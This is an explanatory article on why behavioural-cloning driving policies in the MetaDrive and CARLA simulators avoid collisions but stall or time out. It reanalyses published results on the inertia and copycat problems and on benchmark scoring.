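# Over-cautious imitation policies: why they stay safe but fail to finish, and how to score safety and usefulness together

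## What is a cloned policy, and when is it too cautious?

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to act by copying a demonstrator, which may be a person or another program. While the demonstrator does the task, a computer records each observation and the action that followed it. A neural network then learns from the recordings to output the demonstrator's action for each observation. A policy is any rule that turns observations into actions, so the trained network is called a cloned policy. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, trace the method to ALVINN, a 1980s system whose three-layer network followed a road using images from a front camera.

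Cloned drivers are imperfect copies, so they crash. Some also creep along, or stop and do not start again, so they hit almost nothing but never arrive. This failure is less obvious because a count of collisions makes such a driver look excellent. Most of the evidence on the problem comes from simulated driving, where researchers can let a car crash as often as an experiment requires.

### Learning from a recording

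Suppose a car has to turn left across oncoming traffic at a four-way junction without traffic lights. The demonstrator slows down, lets two cars pass, sees a gap and turns. Ten times a second, the computer stores a row of data containing the camera image, the car's speed, the instruction "turn left", and the positions of the steering wheel, throttle and brake. The row includes the instruction because the image does not show which way the car is supposed to go.

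Pairs of observations and demonstrated actions are all that the method needs, as Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, point out. They write the training objective like this:

θ* = arg min over θ of Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

Here oᵢ is the observation in row i, cᵢ the instruction and aᵢ the demonstrator's action. The policy π has weights θ, and ℓ measures how far its output lies from the demonstrated action. Training adjusts θ to minimize the sum of these distances. Zhu and Zhao give the usual version of ℓ, the squared difference. Codevilla and colleagues use the absolute difference, arguing that it tracks actual driving performance more closely.

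The formula contains no reward. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, trains a policy by trial and error and needs a number that grades what happened. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), for example, rewards a learning driver for every metre of progress, adds a small bonus for speed, and finishes with +10 for arriving or −5 for crashing or leaving the road. Cloning uses the demonstrator's action as the right answer, so nobody has to decide how to weigh a collision against progress, and the car can learn without crashing.

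The early results explain the appeal. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, trained one driver on about 14 hours of human driving and another by reinforcement learning on the equivalent of 12 days. On a navigation task in the training town the cloned driver reached its goal in 86% of runs and the other in 14%. (They had tuned the reinforcement learner only lightly, so the gap overstates the difference between the methods.)

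The sum also has no term for reaching the destination. A throttle error of 0.1 adds the same amount to the sum on an empty straight as in the half second when the gap at the junction opens.

### Why a low error does not ensure good driving

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the recording of the left turn has 160 rows covering 16 seconds, with ten seconds of waiting and then six of turning with the throttle at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A cloned policy matches the demonstrator in every row except the first five after the gap opens, where it outputs zero throttle. It therefore matches in 97% of rows, and its average throttle error is about 0.02 (own arithmetic).

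That is an open-loop test, which compares the policy's outputs with recorded actions. Whether or not an output is right, the next observation comes from the recording. By the sixth row the demonstrator's car is already rolling, so the policy sees a rolling car and correctly presses the throttle.

In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the car. When it outputs zero throttle, the car stays where it is and the next observation looks much like the last one, so the policy never receives the row with the rolling car. If nothing else in the scene changes the output, the car sits at the junction until time runs out. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, describes the same loop for machines in general, where an agent's actions change both its surroundings and the observations available for its next decision. Codevilla and colleagues accordingly warn that models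 that do well on recorded data do not necessarily drive well.

Weighting each row by its importance would stop the average from hiding the five decisive rows in the example, but a second problem would remain. Suppose the cloned policy brakes a little late and stops with the car's nose a metre inside the junction. The demonstrator never stopped there, so no row in the recording shows that view or what to do about it. The policy has to extrapolate, so its next output is more likely to be wrong, which takes the car somewhere even less familiar. Zhu and Zhao describe the result as good performance in situations that the training data cover and poor performance elsewhere, because errors compound. This problem is called distribution shift or covariate shift. The formula sums over observations from the demonstrator's driving, not the ones the policy meets when it drives.

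One way to narrow the gap is DAgger, which Zhu and Zhao summarise as letting the learner drive, asking the demonstrator what it would have done in each situation the learner got into, adding the answers to the training data and repeating. Codevilla and colleagues used another method, injecting short pushes into the demonstrator's steering and keeping the corrections that followed as training data. These pushes should teach a policy how to return to the middle of the lane, but it is harder to see how they would teach it to move off after a needless stop.

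Distribution shift can lead a cloned policy either to crash or to be too cautious. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. One policy crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other ran out of time more often and tended to stop even when there was no hazard. An open-loop error score averages over both kinds of mistake.

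### MetaDrive and CARLA

A closed-loop test at the junction needs a starting point, a finish and a rule for what counts as success. *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios* (2019) uses about the simplest version. In each of 50 trials, the car starts several metres before the junction and has to end up several metres beyond it. Most of the experiments on over-caution use longer routes in one of two simulators.

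Li and colleagues built MetaDrive, which assembles unlimited road maps from blocks such as curves, roundabouts and four-way junctions. Its safety tasks put cones and broken-down vehicles on the road, and each collision adds 1 to the run's cost without ending the run. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses these tasks with a limit of 1,500 steps, or about five minutes of driving (own arithmetic, from the paper's figure of 11 hours for 200,000 steps).

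CARLA simulates towns with realistic graphics, weather, pedestrians and other traffic, and several benchmarks run on it. The original 2017 benchmark logs violations (CARLA calls them infractions) separately from success. Codevilla and colleagues considered this too lenient and introduced NoCrash, in which a collision ends the run as a failure. The current public competition follows CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*.

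| Test | What counts as a violation | What counts as success | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive safety tasks, as Peng and colleagues use them | Hitting a vehicle or obstacle | Reaching the destination, with or without collisions | 1,500 steps |
| Original CARLA benchmark, Dosovitskiy and colleagues | Collisions; driving on the sidewalk or in the opposite lane | Reaching the goal in time, with or without violations | The time the best route takes at 10 km/h |
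| NoCrash, Codevilla and colleagues | Collisions above a set magnitude; red lights reported separately | Reaching the goal in time without such a collision | A time limit for each run |
| Leaderboard 2.1, CARLA | Collisions, red lights, stop signs, failing to yield to emergency vehicles, driving off the road, driving too slowly for nearby traffic, exceeding a scenario's time limit | The main result is a score up to 100 in place of a success rate | 4 minutes for a scenario that blocks the car; shutdown after 180 seconds without action; a limit for the whole route |

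"Success" therefore means different things in different benchmarks. A car that clips a cone and drives on to its destination succeeds in MetaDrive but fails in NoCrash. Even within MetaDrive, the definition of a violation varies between studies. *SafeDreamer* (2023) also counts leaving the road, and *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts speeding as well. An episodic cost, the average number of violations per run, therefore means little unless the reader knows which events were counted. Scoring can also change between versions of the same benchmark. The CARLA team changed how it scores infractions in March 2025 and advises against comparing results from version 2.1 with those from 2.0.

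The time limit also determines how slowly a car can drive before its success rate drops. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give an average distance of 770 metres for the navigation task in the training town. A limit based on 10 km/h allows 277 seconds for that distance. A driver holding a steady 35 km/h needs 79 seconds, and one at half that speed needs 158 (own arithmetic). The slower driver still finishes with almost two minutes to spare, so its slowness doesn't lower its success rate.

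### What counts as over-caution

Over-caution is slowing, waiting or stopping where the demonstrator proceeds and where proceeding is safe. Both halves of the definition matter.

We judge a policy's caution against its demonstrator's because demonstrators differ. The human driver in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) stayed below 60 km/h and tried to avoid collisions, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. A policy that copies this driver faithfully will run red lights, which looks reckless by the traffic code. Codevilla and colleagues used a program as the demonstrator instead. It drove at 35 km/h on straight roads, slowed to about 15 km/h for turns, came to a full stop for a pedestrian less than 5 metres away, and never overtook. A clone of that program that takes a left turn at 15 km/h is doing what it learned to do, but the same speed on an empty straight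 road would be over-cautious. If the clone waits behind a broken-down van until the run ends, the fault lies in the demonstrations, because the program would have waited too.

The second half, that proceeding must be safe, is needed because demonstrators make mistakes, so not every demonstrated action is correct. A clone that brakes where its demonstrator had a near miss has done better than the demonstrator.

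Four kinds of slowness can look alike in a results table. At the junction they are easy to tell apart.

A driver may be slow throughout, approaching a turn at half the demonstrator's speed, turning at half speed and continuing that way down the next road. Peng and colleagues describe their cloned driver in roughly this way, with few collisions, a low average speed and many unfinished runs. But a low average speed doesn't show that a driver was slow throughout, because normal driving broken up by long stops can produce the same average.

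Another cloned policy keeps up with the demonstrator on the open road and hesitates only when it has to make a decision. At a turn, it passes up three gaps that the demonstrator would have taken and goes at the fourth. The run still succeeds if the time limit is generous, but in dense traffic there may not be a fourth gap.

The third case is the stall, in which the car stops at a junction and does not restart after the junction clears, so the run times out. Codevilla and colleagues attribute many stalls to what they call the inertia problem, in which the policy learns from its training data to associate low speed with no acceleration. They count a run as this type of failure if the car stood still and did not try to use the throttle for at least the last eight seconds.

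Finally, a driver may be slow for good reason. If a pedestrian steps out and the clone stops, as the demonstrator would, a measure of over-caution should not penalise the stop, but a raw count of seconds at standstill does.

The boundary of this last case is not always clear. The demonstrator program of Codevilla and colleagues had the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, whereas its clone had one camera image and its own speed. Suppose a parked lorry hides the oncoming lane. The program turns at once because its data show that the lane is empty, while the clone edges forward. This strictly meets the definition of over-caution, because the demonstrator proceeded and proceeding was safe. But edging forward was right given what the clone could see, so it seems fairer to count the case as slowness for good reason, since the clone was slower because it had less information.

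In this literature, "conservative" has two unrelated meanings, and Peng and colleagues use both in one paper. They call their cloned driver conservative because it drives slowly. They also test conservative Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that works from recorded data. A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. For actions absent from the recordings, there is nothing to check the estimate against, so it can be far too high. Conservative Q-learning corrects for this by aiming for a lower bound on the true value, which gives the policy less reason to pick untested actions. A policy trained this way need not drive slowly. If the recorded driver moved off briskly at junctions, staying close to the recordings means doing the same. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the driver trained with conservative Q-learning reached its destination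 more often than the cloned one.

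## What do experiments show about cloned policies that are safe but do not finish?

The best-documented case is a cloned driver that Peng and colleagues trained in MetaDrive. They needed it only for comparison, to show that a learning car does better when an expert stands by to take over. The cloned driver averaged 0.13 violations per run, the lowest of any policy in their main comparison, but failed to reach its destination in 43% of its runs.

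### A tenth of the demonstrator's violations

Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program as the demonstrator, with double the usual penalty for violations and extra penalties for dangerous actions. It drove 250,000 steps on 100 training scenes, and the cloned policy learned from the recording. Each observation included the car's own state, directions to the destination and 240 distance readings to objects within 50 metres, but no camera image. The researchers ran the tests on 50 other scenes and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

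They trained several other learners for comparison, including DAgger and conservative Q-learning, which appeared in the previous section. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) lets the learner drive and trains it to make its runs resemble the demonstrator's. EGPO, the researchers' own method, also lets the learner drive, but the demonstrator takes over whenever the learner picks an action the demonstrator would be very unlikely to take. Return is the total reward collected in a run, and the ± figures give the spread over repetitions.

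| Policy | Violations per run | Success rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 1.26 ± 0.57 | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 392 ± 99 |
| Cloned policy | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 0.57 ± 0.12 | 362 ± 6 |
| DAgger | 0.67 ± 0.23 | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 346 ± 23 |
| GAIL | 0.68 ± 0.20 | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 310 ± 12 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.24 ± 0.30 | 0.72 ± 0.11 | 374 ± 9 |
| EGPO | 0.56 ± 0.35 | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 388 ± 10 |

The cloned policy averaged 15.05 km/h. The EGPO driver averaged 27.52 km/h, which Peng and colleagues describe as similar to the demonstrator's speed. The clone therefore drove at a little over half the demonstrator's speed and had about a tenth as many violations.

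Some differences in the table are more reliable than others. The gap in success rate between the clone and EGPO is 0.28, more than twice the larger of their two spreads. The gap in violations between the clone and conservative Q-learning is 0.11, smaller than either spread, so the clone may not have been the safest of the six. Conservative Q-learning used the same recording and started its training as a clone, but it reached the destination more often. It also learned from the rewards, which a clone ignores. The recording therefore contained enough information to train a driver with a success rate above 0.57.

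A low success rate alone does not show that a policy is cautious. Peng and colleagues also trained a policy with the demonstrator's algorithm on a smaller scale. It arrived in only 43% of its runs, fewer than the clone, and had 1.03 violations per run. The clone also often failed to arrive, but it hit almost nothing.

### Why the return looks normal

The clone's return is only 7% below EGPO's, although its success rate is a third lower, so the returns alone barely reveal the problem. A car earns points for progress along the route and 20 more for arriving, for a total of roughly 400 on a complete run. Stopping just short of the destination therefore loses it little more than the 20 points.

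The same figures suggest that the clone got more than halfway, on average, in the runs it did not finish (all own arithmetic). Without the arrival bonus, the clone's average return is about 351 points and EGPO's is about 371. The estimate assumes that all routes are equally long. If EGPO's unsuccessful runs covered nearly the whole route, a full route is worth about 371 points, and the clone's unfinished runs covered 87% of it on average. If EGPO's unsuccessful runs covered nothing at all, a full route is worth about 437 points, and the clone's unfinished runs covered 54%. These percentages are rough because real routes differ in length and a slow car is more likely to fail on the long ones.

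### At least three runs in ten ended without an arrival or a violation

Peng and colleagues do not report how many runs ended at the time limit, but a lower limit follows from their averages. Let s be the share of runs that succeed and v the share with at least one violation. Every run of the second kind adds at least 1 to the total cost, so v cannot exceed the average cost of 0.13. The share of runs with neither an arrival nor a violation is then at least

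1 − s − v ≥ 1 − 0.57 − 0.13 = 0.30 (own arithmetic).

That is 70% of the clone's unfinished runs. The true share could be as high as 43% of all runs, if all the violations happened in runs that succeeded. Collisions do not end a run in these tasks, so a run without an arrival or a violation must have lasted until the time limit.

This holds only if every failure that ends a run early adds at least 1 to the cost. If leaving the road ended a run without adding to the cost, some of the 30% could be cars that drove off the road. Leaving the road probably does add 1, although Peng and colleagues list only collisions with vehicles, cones and warning triangles. When they removed the part of EGPO that discourages the learner from relying on the demonstrator, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road in every run, and the cost was 1.00 ± 0.00. Unless the car hit exactly one object every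 time, that cost must have come from leaving the road. *SafeDreamer* also adds 1 for leaving the road in its own MetaDrive tests. The 30% is therefore probably right, although nobody has confirmed it from logs of individual runs, and with only five repetitions it could easily be off by ten percentage points.

The same calculation gives 4% for conservative Q-learning. It is uninformative for DAgger, GAIL and EGPO because their average costs are larger than their shares of unfinished runs, so all or none of their unfinished runs could have involved violations.

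The time limit suggests that the car stood still for long stretches in the runs that timed out. If a point of reward stands for a metre, the longer of the two estimates above makes a full route 437 metres, which takes about 105 seconds at a steady 15 km/h. The limit of 1,500 steps is about five minutes on Peng and colleagues' figures. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) counts about 36,000 steps to the hour in the same simulator, which makes the limit two and a half minutes. On either figure, a car moving steadily at 15 km/h would have arrived in time (own arithmetic), so the runs that timed out must have been much slower than the average. Peng and colleagues describe a driver with a low average speed, but their numbers better fit a driver that moves at a fair pace and sometimes stalls.

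### Clones of human drivers

Four other sets of MetaDrive results look quite different. In each, people drove the car, and their recordings were much shorter.

Li, Peng and Zhou collected an hour of human driving, about 36,000 steps. Their human driver reached the destination in 98% of runs with 0.16 violations per run, far better than the program that Peng and colleagues used. The clone of this driver arrived in 1% of test runs and averaged one violation per run. Peng and colleagues had found a similar result in a small trial, in which a person drove 15,000 steps on a single map and the clone never arrived. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) reports 7% success and more than two crashes per run after 30,000 human steps.

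The last result appears in two papers by largely the same researchers and should count as one experiment. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a clone on 50,000 human steps, and *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports an identical row. The last column of the table below gives the clone's return divided by its demonstrator's (my calculation).

| Source | Recording | Demonstrator's success and violations per run | Clone's violations per run | Clone's success | Clone's share of the demonstrator's return |
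|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, main experiment | 250,000 steps by a program | 0.86 and 1.26 | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 0.57 ± 0.12 | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues, small trial | 15,000 steps by a person | 0.95 and 0.30 | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 0 | 15% |
| *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* | 30,000 steps by a person | 0.97 and 0.39 | 2.17 ± 0.65 | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 33% |
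| Li, Peng and Zhou | 36,000 steps by a person | 0.98 and 0.16 | 1.00 ± 0.45 | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 28% |
| *From Learning to Mastery* and *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* | 50,000 steps by a person | 0.97 and 0.39 | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0 | 16% |

In the small trial, the clone had almost exactly one violation in every run and collected 15% of the human's return. That consistency suggests the car left the road early each time, which ends the run. A car that carried on after a collision would sometimes hit two things and sometimes none. A clone that leaves the road early is neither safe nor useful, and one violation per run makes it look safer than it is because it spends so little time on the road.

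Li, Peng and Zhou's results show how large this effect can be. They also tried intervention-weighted regression, in which a person takes over when the learner goes wrong and the corrections get extra weight in further rounds of cloning. The resulting policy reached its destination in 64% of runs and had 3.39 violations per run, more than three times as many as the plain clone. Per point of return, the two had nearly the same number of violations (own arithmetic), so most of the extra violations came with the extra driving.

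### A cost of 0.12 with no arrivals

The 2025 clone is the hardest to interpret. With 0.12 violations per run, it looks as safe as the clone in Peng and colleagues' main experiment, but it never reached its destination. If leaving the road counted as a violation in this set-up too, at least 88% of its runs ended at the time limit (own arithmetic), and it would be the most extreme case of a safe driver that doesn't finish. If leaving the road did not count, the clone may have driven off it in every run.

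The two papers define cost as collisions with vehicles and obstacles, and they penalize leaving the road separately by deducting 5 points from the reward. Taken literally, this means the low cost doesn't show whether the car stayed on the road. But the second paper also tested GAIL, which had 1.07 violations per run, no arrivals and an even lower return than the clone. Those results fit a car that leaves the road early and has that counted as a violation, but they also fit a car that hits one obstacle per run.

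With a return of 59 points, the clone probably moved some way from the start, but it could then have stopped or left the road. Neither paper reports the average speed or how each run ended, either of which would have shown which happened. The figures for the human recording also need checking. Both tables list 23 crashes in total and an average of 0.39 per run, but 23 crashes over the 100 runs mentioned in the second paper would average 0.23. This clone may be a case of over-caution, but it shouldn't carry much weight as evidence.

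For comparison, Li, Peng and Zhou did produce a car that certainly stood still. In one variant of their method, which learns from human takeovers, they charged the learner a fixed penalty for every takeover. They found that it stayed at its starting point throughout the tests. It still averaged 0.42 violations per run, presumably because other vehicles ran into it. So even a parked car does not guarantee a cost of zero in MetaDrive. (This variant had a single training run, so the exact figure means little.)

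### When does a clone end up safe but slow?

Demonstrator quality does not explain the difference. All the human drivers arrived more often than the program and had fewer violations, yet their clones arrived far less often than the program's.

The amount of data is a more likely explanation. At 36,000 steps to the hour, the human recordings last between 25 minutes and an hour and 23 minutes, while the program's lasts about seven hours (own arithmetic). Li, Peng and Zhou found that 10,000 or 20,000 human steps were too few to teach a policy basic driving skills, so they used 30,000 to prepare the learners that a person would later correct. Even after four more rounds of human corrections, one of these learners, HG-DAgger, had only 4% success and 2.38 violations per run. The problem with the human recordings was not limited to cloning, since Conservative Q-learning also did poorly on them,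 with 11% success and 6.82 violations per run, compared with 72% and 0.24 on the program's recording.

The driver and the number of training scenes also differed between these studies, along with the length of the recording. The program chose its actions from the same kind of observation as its clone. A person watches the road on a screen and reacts with a delay, so the action stored in a row may be a response to something that happened several rows earlier. Such rows are harder for a clone to learn from, however many there are. The number of training scenes ranged from a single map in the small trial to 100 in the main experiment. None of these studies changed one factor while holding the others fixed. An experiment could separate the effect of the recording's length from the effect of who drove by cutting the program's recording to 36,000 steps or having a person drive 250,000.

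From the table, I think a clone has to be fairly competent before it can be over-cautious. The clone in the main experiment collected 92% of its demonstrator's return, so it could keep to the road and get past most obstacles. Its remaining fault was a tendency to go too slowly or stop. The clones of human drivers mostly failed before caution could matter. This explanation fits every row except perhaps the last, but it rests on one clear example of a clone that was safe and slow.

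More data would not necessarily turn a slow clone into a good driver. Codevilla and colleagues found diminishing returns in CARLA after a certain amount of data, and performance in unseen conditions got worse. They attribute this to most driving data showing a few simple behaviours, so a longer recording adds many more examples of these but few of the rare situations where a driver has to react.

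### The same data can produce a crasher or a waiter

Codevilla and colleagues' experiments also show that the training data do not determine whether a clone crashes or waits. Two of their policies, described in the previous section, differed only in the random seed, yet one crashed and the other waited. By default, they trained their clones on ten hours of driving by a program, about as much as in Peng and colleagues' main experiment, although their clones saw a camera image instead of distance readings.

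The researchers trace this sensitivity to the way a network learns. Training works through the recording in small batches and assumes that the examples are independent of one another. Rows from a drive are not, because each looks much like the one before it. The order in which the network meets the examples can then affect what it learns, as can its initial weights. To separate the sources of variation, they write

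Var(π) = E_D[ Var_I(π | D) ] + Var_D( E_I[π | D] ).

Here D is the training dataset and I is the randomness in initialization. The first term measures how much policies trained on the same data differ, averaged over datasets. The second measures how much the average policy changes from one dataset to another. The first term covers differences like the one between the crasher and the waiter. Codevilla and colleagues tried to reduce this variation by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but this did not remove it.

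In practice, experiments measure the variance of a policy's benchmark score, and a success rate cannot distinguish crashing from timing out. Suppose one clone reaches its destination in half its runs and crashes once in each of the others, while a second reaches its destination in half its runs and times out in the rest. Both have a 50% success rate. Averaging their results gives 0.25 violations per run and timeouts in a quarter of runs, which describes neither clone.

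The cloned policy's cost of 0.13 ± 0.17 is an average over five clones. Since cost cannot be negative and the spread exceeds the mean, at least one clone must have averaged more than 0.2 violations per run (own arithmetic). The speed of 15.05 km/h could come from five similar drivers, or from a few that hardly moved and others that drove almost normally.

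## Why does a cloned driver that has stopped fail to start again?

While a car waits at a red light, the recording gains hundreds of nearly identical rows that pair zero speed with zero throttle, but only one row in which the driver moves off. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the inertia problem to this imbalance. A clone can learn to stay still whenever its speed is zero without learning anything about traffic lights, in which case a green light won't make it move.

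### One row in 300

Suppose the demonstrator waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the computer stores ten rows of data a second, the rate in Codevilla and colleagues' recordings. In the first 299 rows, the light is red and the speed and throttle are both zero. In row 300, the light is green, the car is still stationary, and the demonstrator presses the throttle to 0.6.

A policy could fit these rows by learning to go on green, which gives the right action in all 300. It could also learn to repeat the previous action, which is right in 299, or 99.7% (own arithmetic), so the two policies are almost impossible to tell apart on the recording. In a closed-loop test, the policy that goes on green drives off, but the one that repeats the previous action never moves, because the previous action is now its own, which was to stay stopped.

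Going on green produces less error than keeping a standing car still, but it is much harder to learn. A traffic light covers only a few pixels, and Codevilla and colleagues cropped and shrank each camera image to 200 by 88. The speed, by contrast, reaches the network as a single number. They included it because a policy cannot otherwise learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. Once a network has learned to keep a standing car still, only one row in 300 produces an error, so training has little left to correct.

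If the network cannot make out the light at all, the training objective favours standing still. The throttle value that minimises total absolute error over the 300 rows is their median, which is zero. The value that minimises squared error is their average, 0.002, which would not move a car either (own arithmetic).

Codevilla and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained an older, eight-layer network on their new recordings. They report that the network lacked the capacity to learn the more complex actions and fitted only the stretches where the demonstrator was stopped at traffic lights.

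### How a rare mistake can take up most of a run

A model with two states, moving and standing, shows how much a small error can cost. In each frame, a moving car stops with probability q and a standing car restarts with probability r. Let s be the share of time the car spends standing. Over a long drive the car must restart as often as it stops, so (1 − s)q = sr, which gives

s = q / (q + r).

At ten frames a second, a demonstrator that stops with probability q = 1/600 per frame and restarts with probability r = 1/300 drives for a minute on average, then stands for 30 seconds, so it spends one third of its time standing. A clone with the same q but r = 1/3000 stands for five minutes on average and spends five sixths of its time standing (own arithmetic). One such stop would use up the whole time limit for an average navigation route in the original CARLA benchmark.

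Failing to restart would barely change the clone's score on an open-loop test. The demonstrator restarts in one frame out of 900, and the clone misses nine in ten of those restarts, so it makes about one extra mistake per 1,000 frames (own arithmetic).

This clone eventually restarts because its actions in the model are random. But if a policy cannot tell green from red, the most likely action for a stopped car is always to stay. A policy that always takes the most likely action then has an r of zero, and its first stop lasts until the run times out. This happens whether the car braked for a red light or a shadow.

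### How often do cloned drivers stall?

Codevilla and colleagues used the eight-second rule described earlier and found that the share of runs lost to inertia rose with the amount of training data. They show these rates only as charts, but they also list how runs ended for policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving. The table below gives the percentage of runs that timed out. Timeouts include stalls and any other runs that were too slow.

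| Test conditions | Empty town, 10 hours | Empty town, 100 hours | Regular traffic, 10 hours | Regular traffic, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| New weather | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| New town | 12.7 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| New town and new weather | 4.0 | 42.0 | 6.0 | 28.0 |

The large increase appears only where both the town and the weather were new. In the new town with familiar weather, timeouts fell. On these figures, then, more data makes inertia worse mainly in conditions far from the training data. The percentages are averages over three runs of the benchmark, but an unlucky training run could still explain the 42%. However, a chart averaged over four training runs also shows inertia becoming more common with more data, for networks that were not pretrained on ImageNet.

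In the empty town there are no cars or pedestrians, so traffic lights are the only good reason to stop. Yet in the new town and weather, 78% of the 100-hour policy's light crossings were on red, up from 64% for the 10-hour policy. Since it crossed mostly on red, obeying the lights doesn't explain why it still timed out in 42% of its runs. These results fit a policy that has learned to stay stopped once it has stopped, but they also fit one that often mistakes red for green and green for red.

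Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) provide evidence on both explanations in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a driver on ten hours of the same recordings and gave it the current speed and its own previous steering, throttle and brake commands along with the image. In the training town and weather, the simplest version stalled by the eight-second rule in 17% of runs on empty streets, 9% in regular traffic and 16% in dense traffic. Stalls accounted for nearly all its timeouts.

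The paper's stall rates for new weather need correcting. It lists a rate of 40% in the empty town, but elsewhere reports that the same driver succeeds in 72% of those runs and times out in 20%. Every stall rate it gives for new weather is exactly twice the matching timeout rate, so the true figure for the empty town is probably 20% or less.

The researchers were surprised that stalls were most common in the empty town. They suggest that in traffic, other cars moving off can prompt a standing car to do the same, which in the two-state model means a higher r. The 100-hour policy in the table above also timed out more often in the empty town (42%) than in regular traffic (28%). But traffic also causes collisions, and some of the cars that crashed might otherwise have stalled later and timed out. In the new town and weather, 29% of that policy's runs in regular traffic ended in a collision, compared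 with 3% in the empty town (own arithmetic).

To find out why cars were still stalling, Cultrera and colleagues examined 50 runs in which a car got stuck at a traffic light. They took the part of the image with the most weight in the network's stop-or-go stage and searched the training images for parts that the network represented most similarly. When the car was stuck at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light in 56% of cases, a pedestrian crossing in 18% and a vehicle in 3%. In many of these runs, the car was probably waiting for a red light or an obstacle that was not there.

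The eight-second rule counts such a car as a case of inertia, although its mistake is in perception. The 56% should not be applied to cloned drivers in general, because these runs came from an improved driver with an extra stage trained to predict whether to stop or go. That stage had already removed most stalls, so misread lights would make up a larger share of what remained.

A simple test could separate the two causes by changing the speed input of a policy stalled at a green light from zero to 10 km/h while keeping the image the same. If the policy then presses the throttle, the zero speed input was keeping it stopped. If it doesn't, the fault more likely lies in how it processes the image.

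### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

Inertia is a form of causal confusion, a wider class of errors that de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named in their 2019 paper *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. A clone is causally confused when it learns to act on something that accompanied the demonstrator's actions but didn't cause them. At a red light, the demonstrator stays off the throttle because of the light, but the car's speed is also zero, so a clone can learn to stay off the throttle whenever the car is stopped.

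Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that in many reported cases the misleading clue is the demonstrator's previous action. They call this the copycat problem and expect it when two conditions hold:

- The demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time, so the previous action is usually a good guess for the next one.
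- The policy can easily recover the previous action from its observations.

The red light meets both conditions because the throttle stays the same for 299 rows and a speed of zero shows that nobody was pressing it a moment ago.

The second condition explains why giving a policy more information can make it drive worse. A single camera image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. Adding the last few images can show this, but they also show how the clone's own car has been moving, and therefore what the demonstrator has just done. Wen and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which policies with a history of observations performed worse at the task than policies with only the latest one. The history did make the policies better at predicting the demonstrator in demonstrations held back from training, so they had not simply memorised their training data.

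To test directly whether clones copy their own previous actions, Wen and colleagues trained clones on six simulated robot tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The clones received joint positions from the last two time steps but no velocities. The researchers then used a separate network to predict the next action of both clones and demonstrators from the previous nine actions alone. On every task, its errors were smaller for the clone than for the demonstrator, by a factor of about 3 to 38 (own arithmetic), which showed that the clones were repeating themselves more. One clone fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same action when it should have bent. Some clones of a running robot called Half-Cheetah never started to move from rest, much like a car that stays stopped at a light.

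Hopper, a one-legged robot, shows how misleading the prediction error can be. The ordinary clone with a history had an error of 0.0009 on held-out demonstrations and earned an average reward of 293. The researchers trained another clone in a way that discouraged it from storing the previous action. Its error was about ten times higher, at 0.0095, but it earned 683. (The demonstrator earned 1,780, so neither hopped well.)

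On five of the six tasks, the clone with a history scored higher than the clone without one, so history was not harmful overall in these tests. The experiment mainly supports a weaker claim, that copying keeps a policy from getting the full benefit of its history.

### When copying is the cheapest solution

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, treat inertia as a special case of the copycat problem and explain when training will favour copying. They call a row a changepoint if the demonstrator's action cannot be predicted well from its previous actions. In the red-light example, row 300 is the only one. If each changepoint counts as an error of 1 and all other rows as 0, the average error of a pure copying policy equals the share of changepoints, ε. Training prefers copying to driving well when

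MSE(θ*) > ε.

Here θ* stands for the weights of the policy that would perform best in a closed-loop test, and MSE(θ*) is that policy's average squared error on the recording. This error is above zero because even a good driver will not match every recorded action. In the red-light example, ε is 1/300, or about 0.33%. Suppose a policy that reads traffic lights well still gets 1% of the rows wrong. It drives far better than the copying policy, but its training error is three times as high (own arithmetic).

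Longer waits favor copying because they lower ε. Noisy demonstrations and cluttered images also favor it because they raise the error of the good policy. More hours of the same kind of driving don't change ε. That may explain why more data doesn't fix inertia, but not why the problem got worse in the new town and weather.

The researchers acknowledge that the argument is not rigorous. A network could copy most of the time and respond to the light when it changes, which would give a lower error than copying alone. The inequality doesn't exclude such a policy, but training may not find it. Wen and colleagues checked a cloned driver's errors along a recorded CARLA drive that it had not trained on. The errors peaked at the same moments as those of a policy that saw only past actions, as one would expect if the clone had learned largely to copy.

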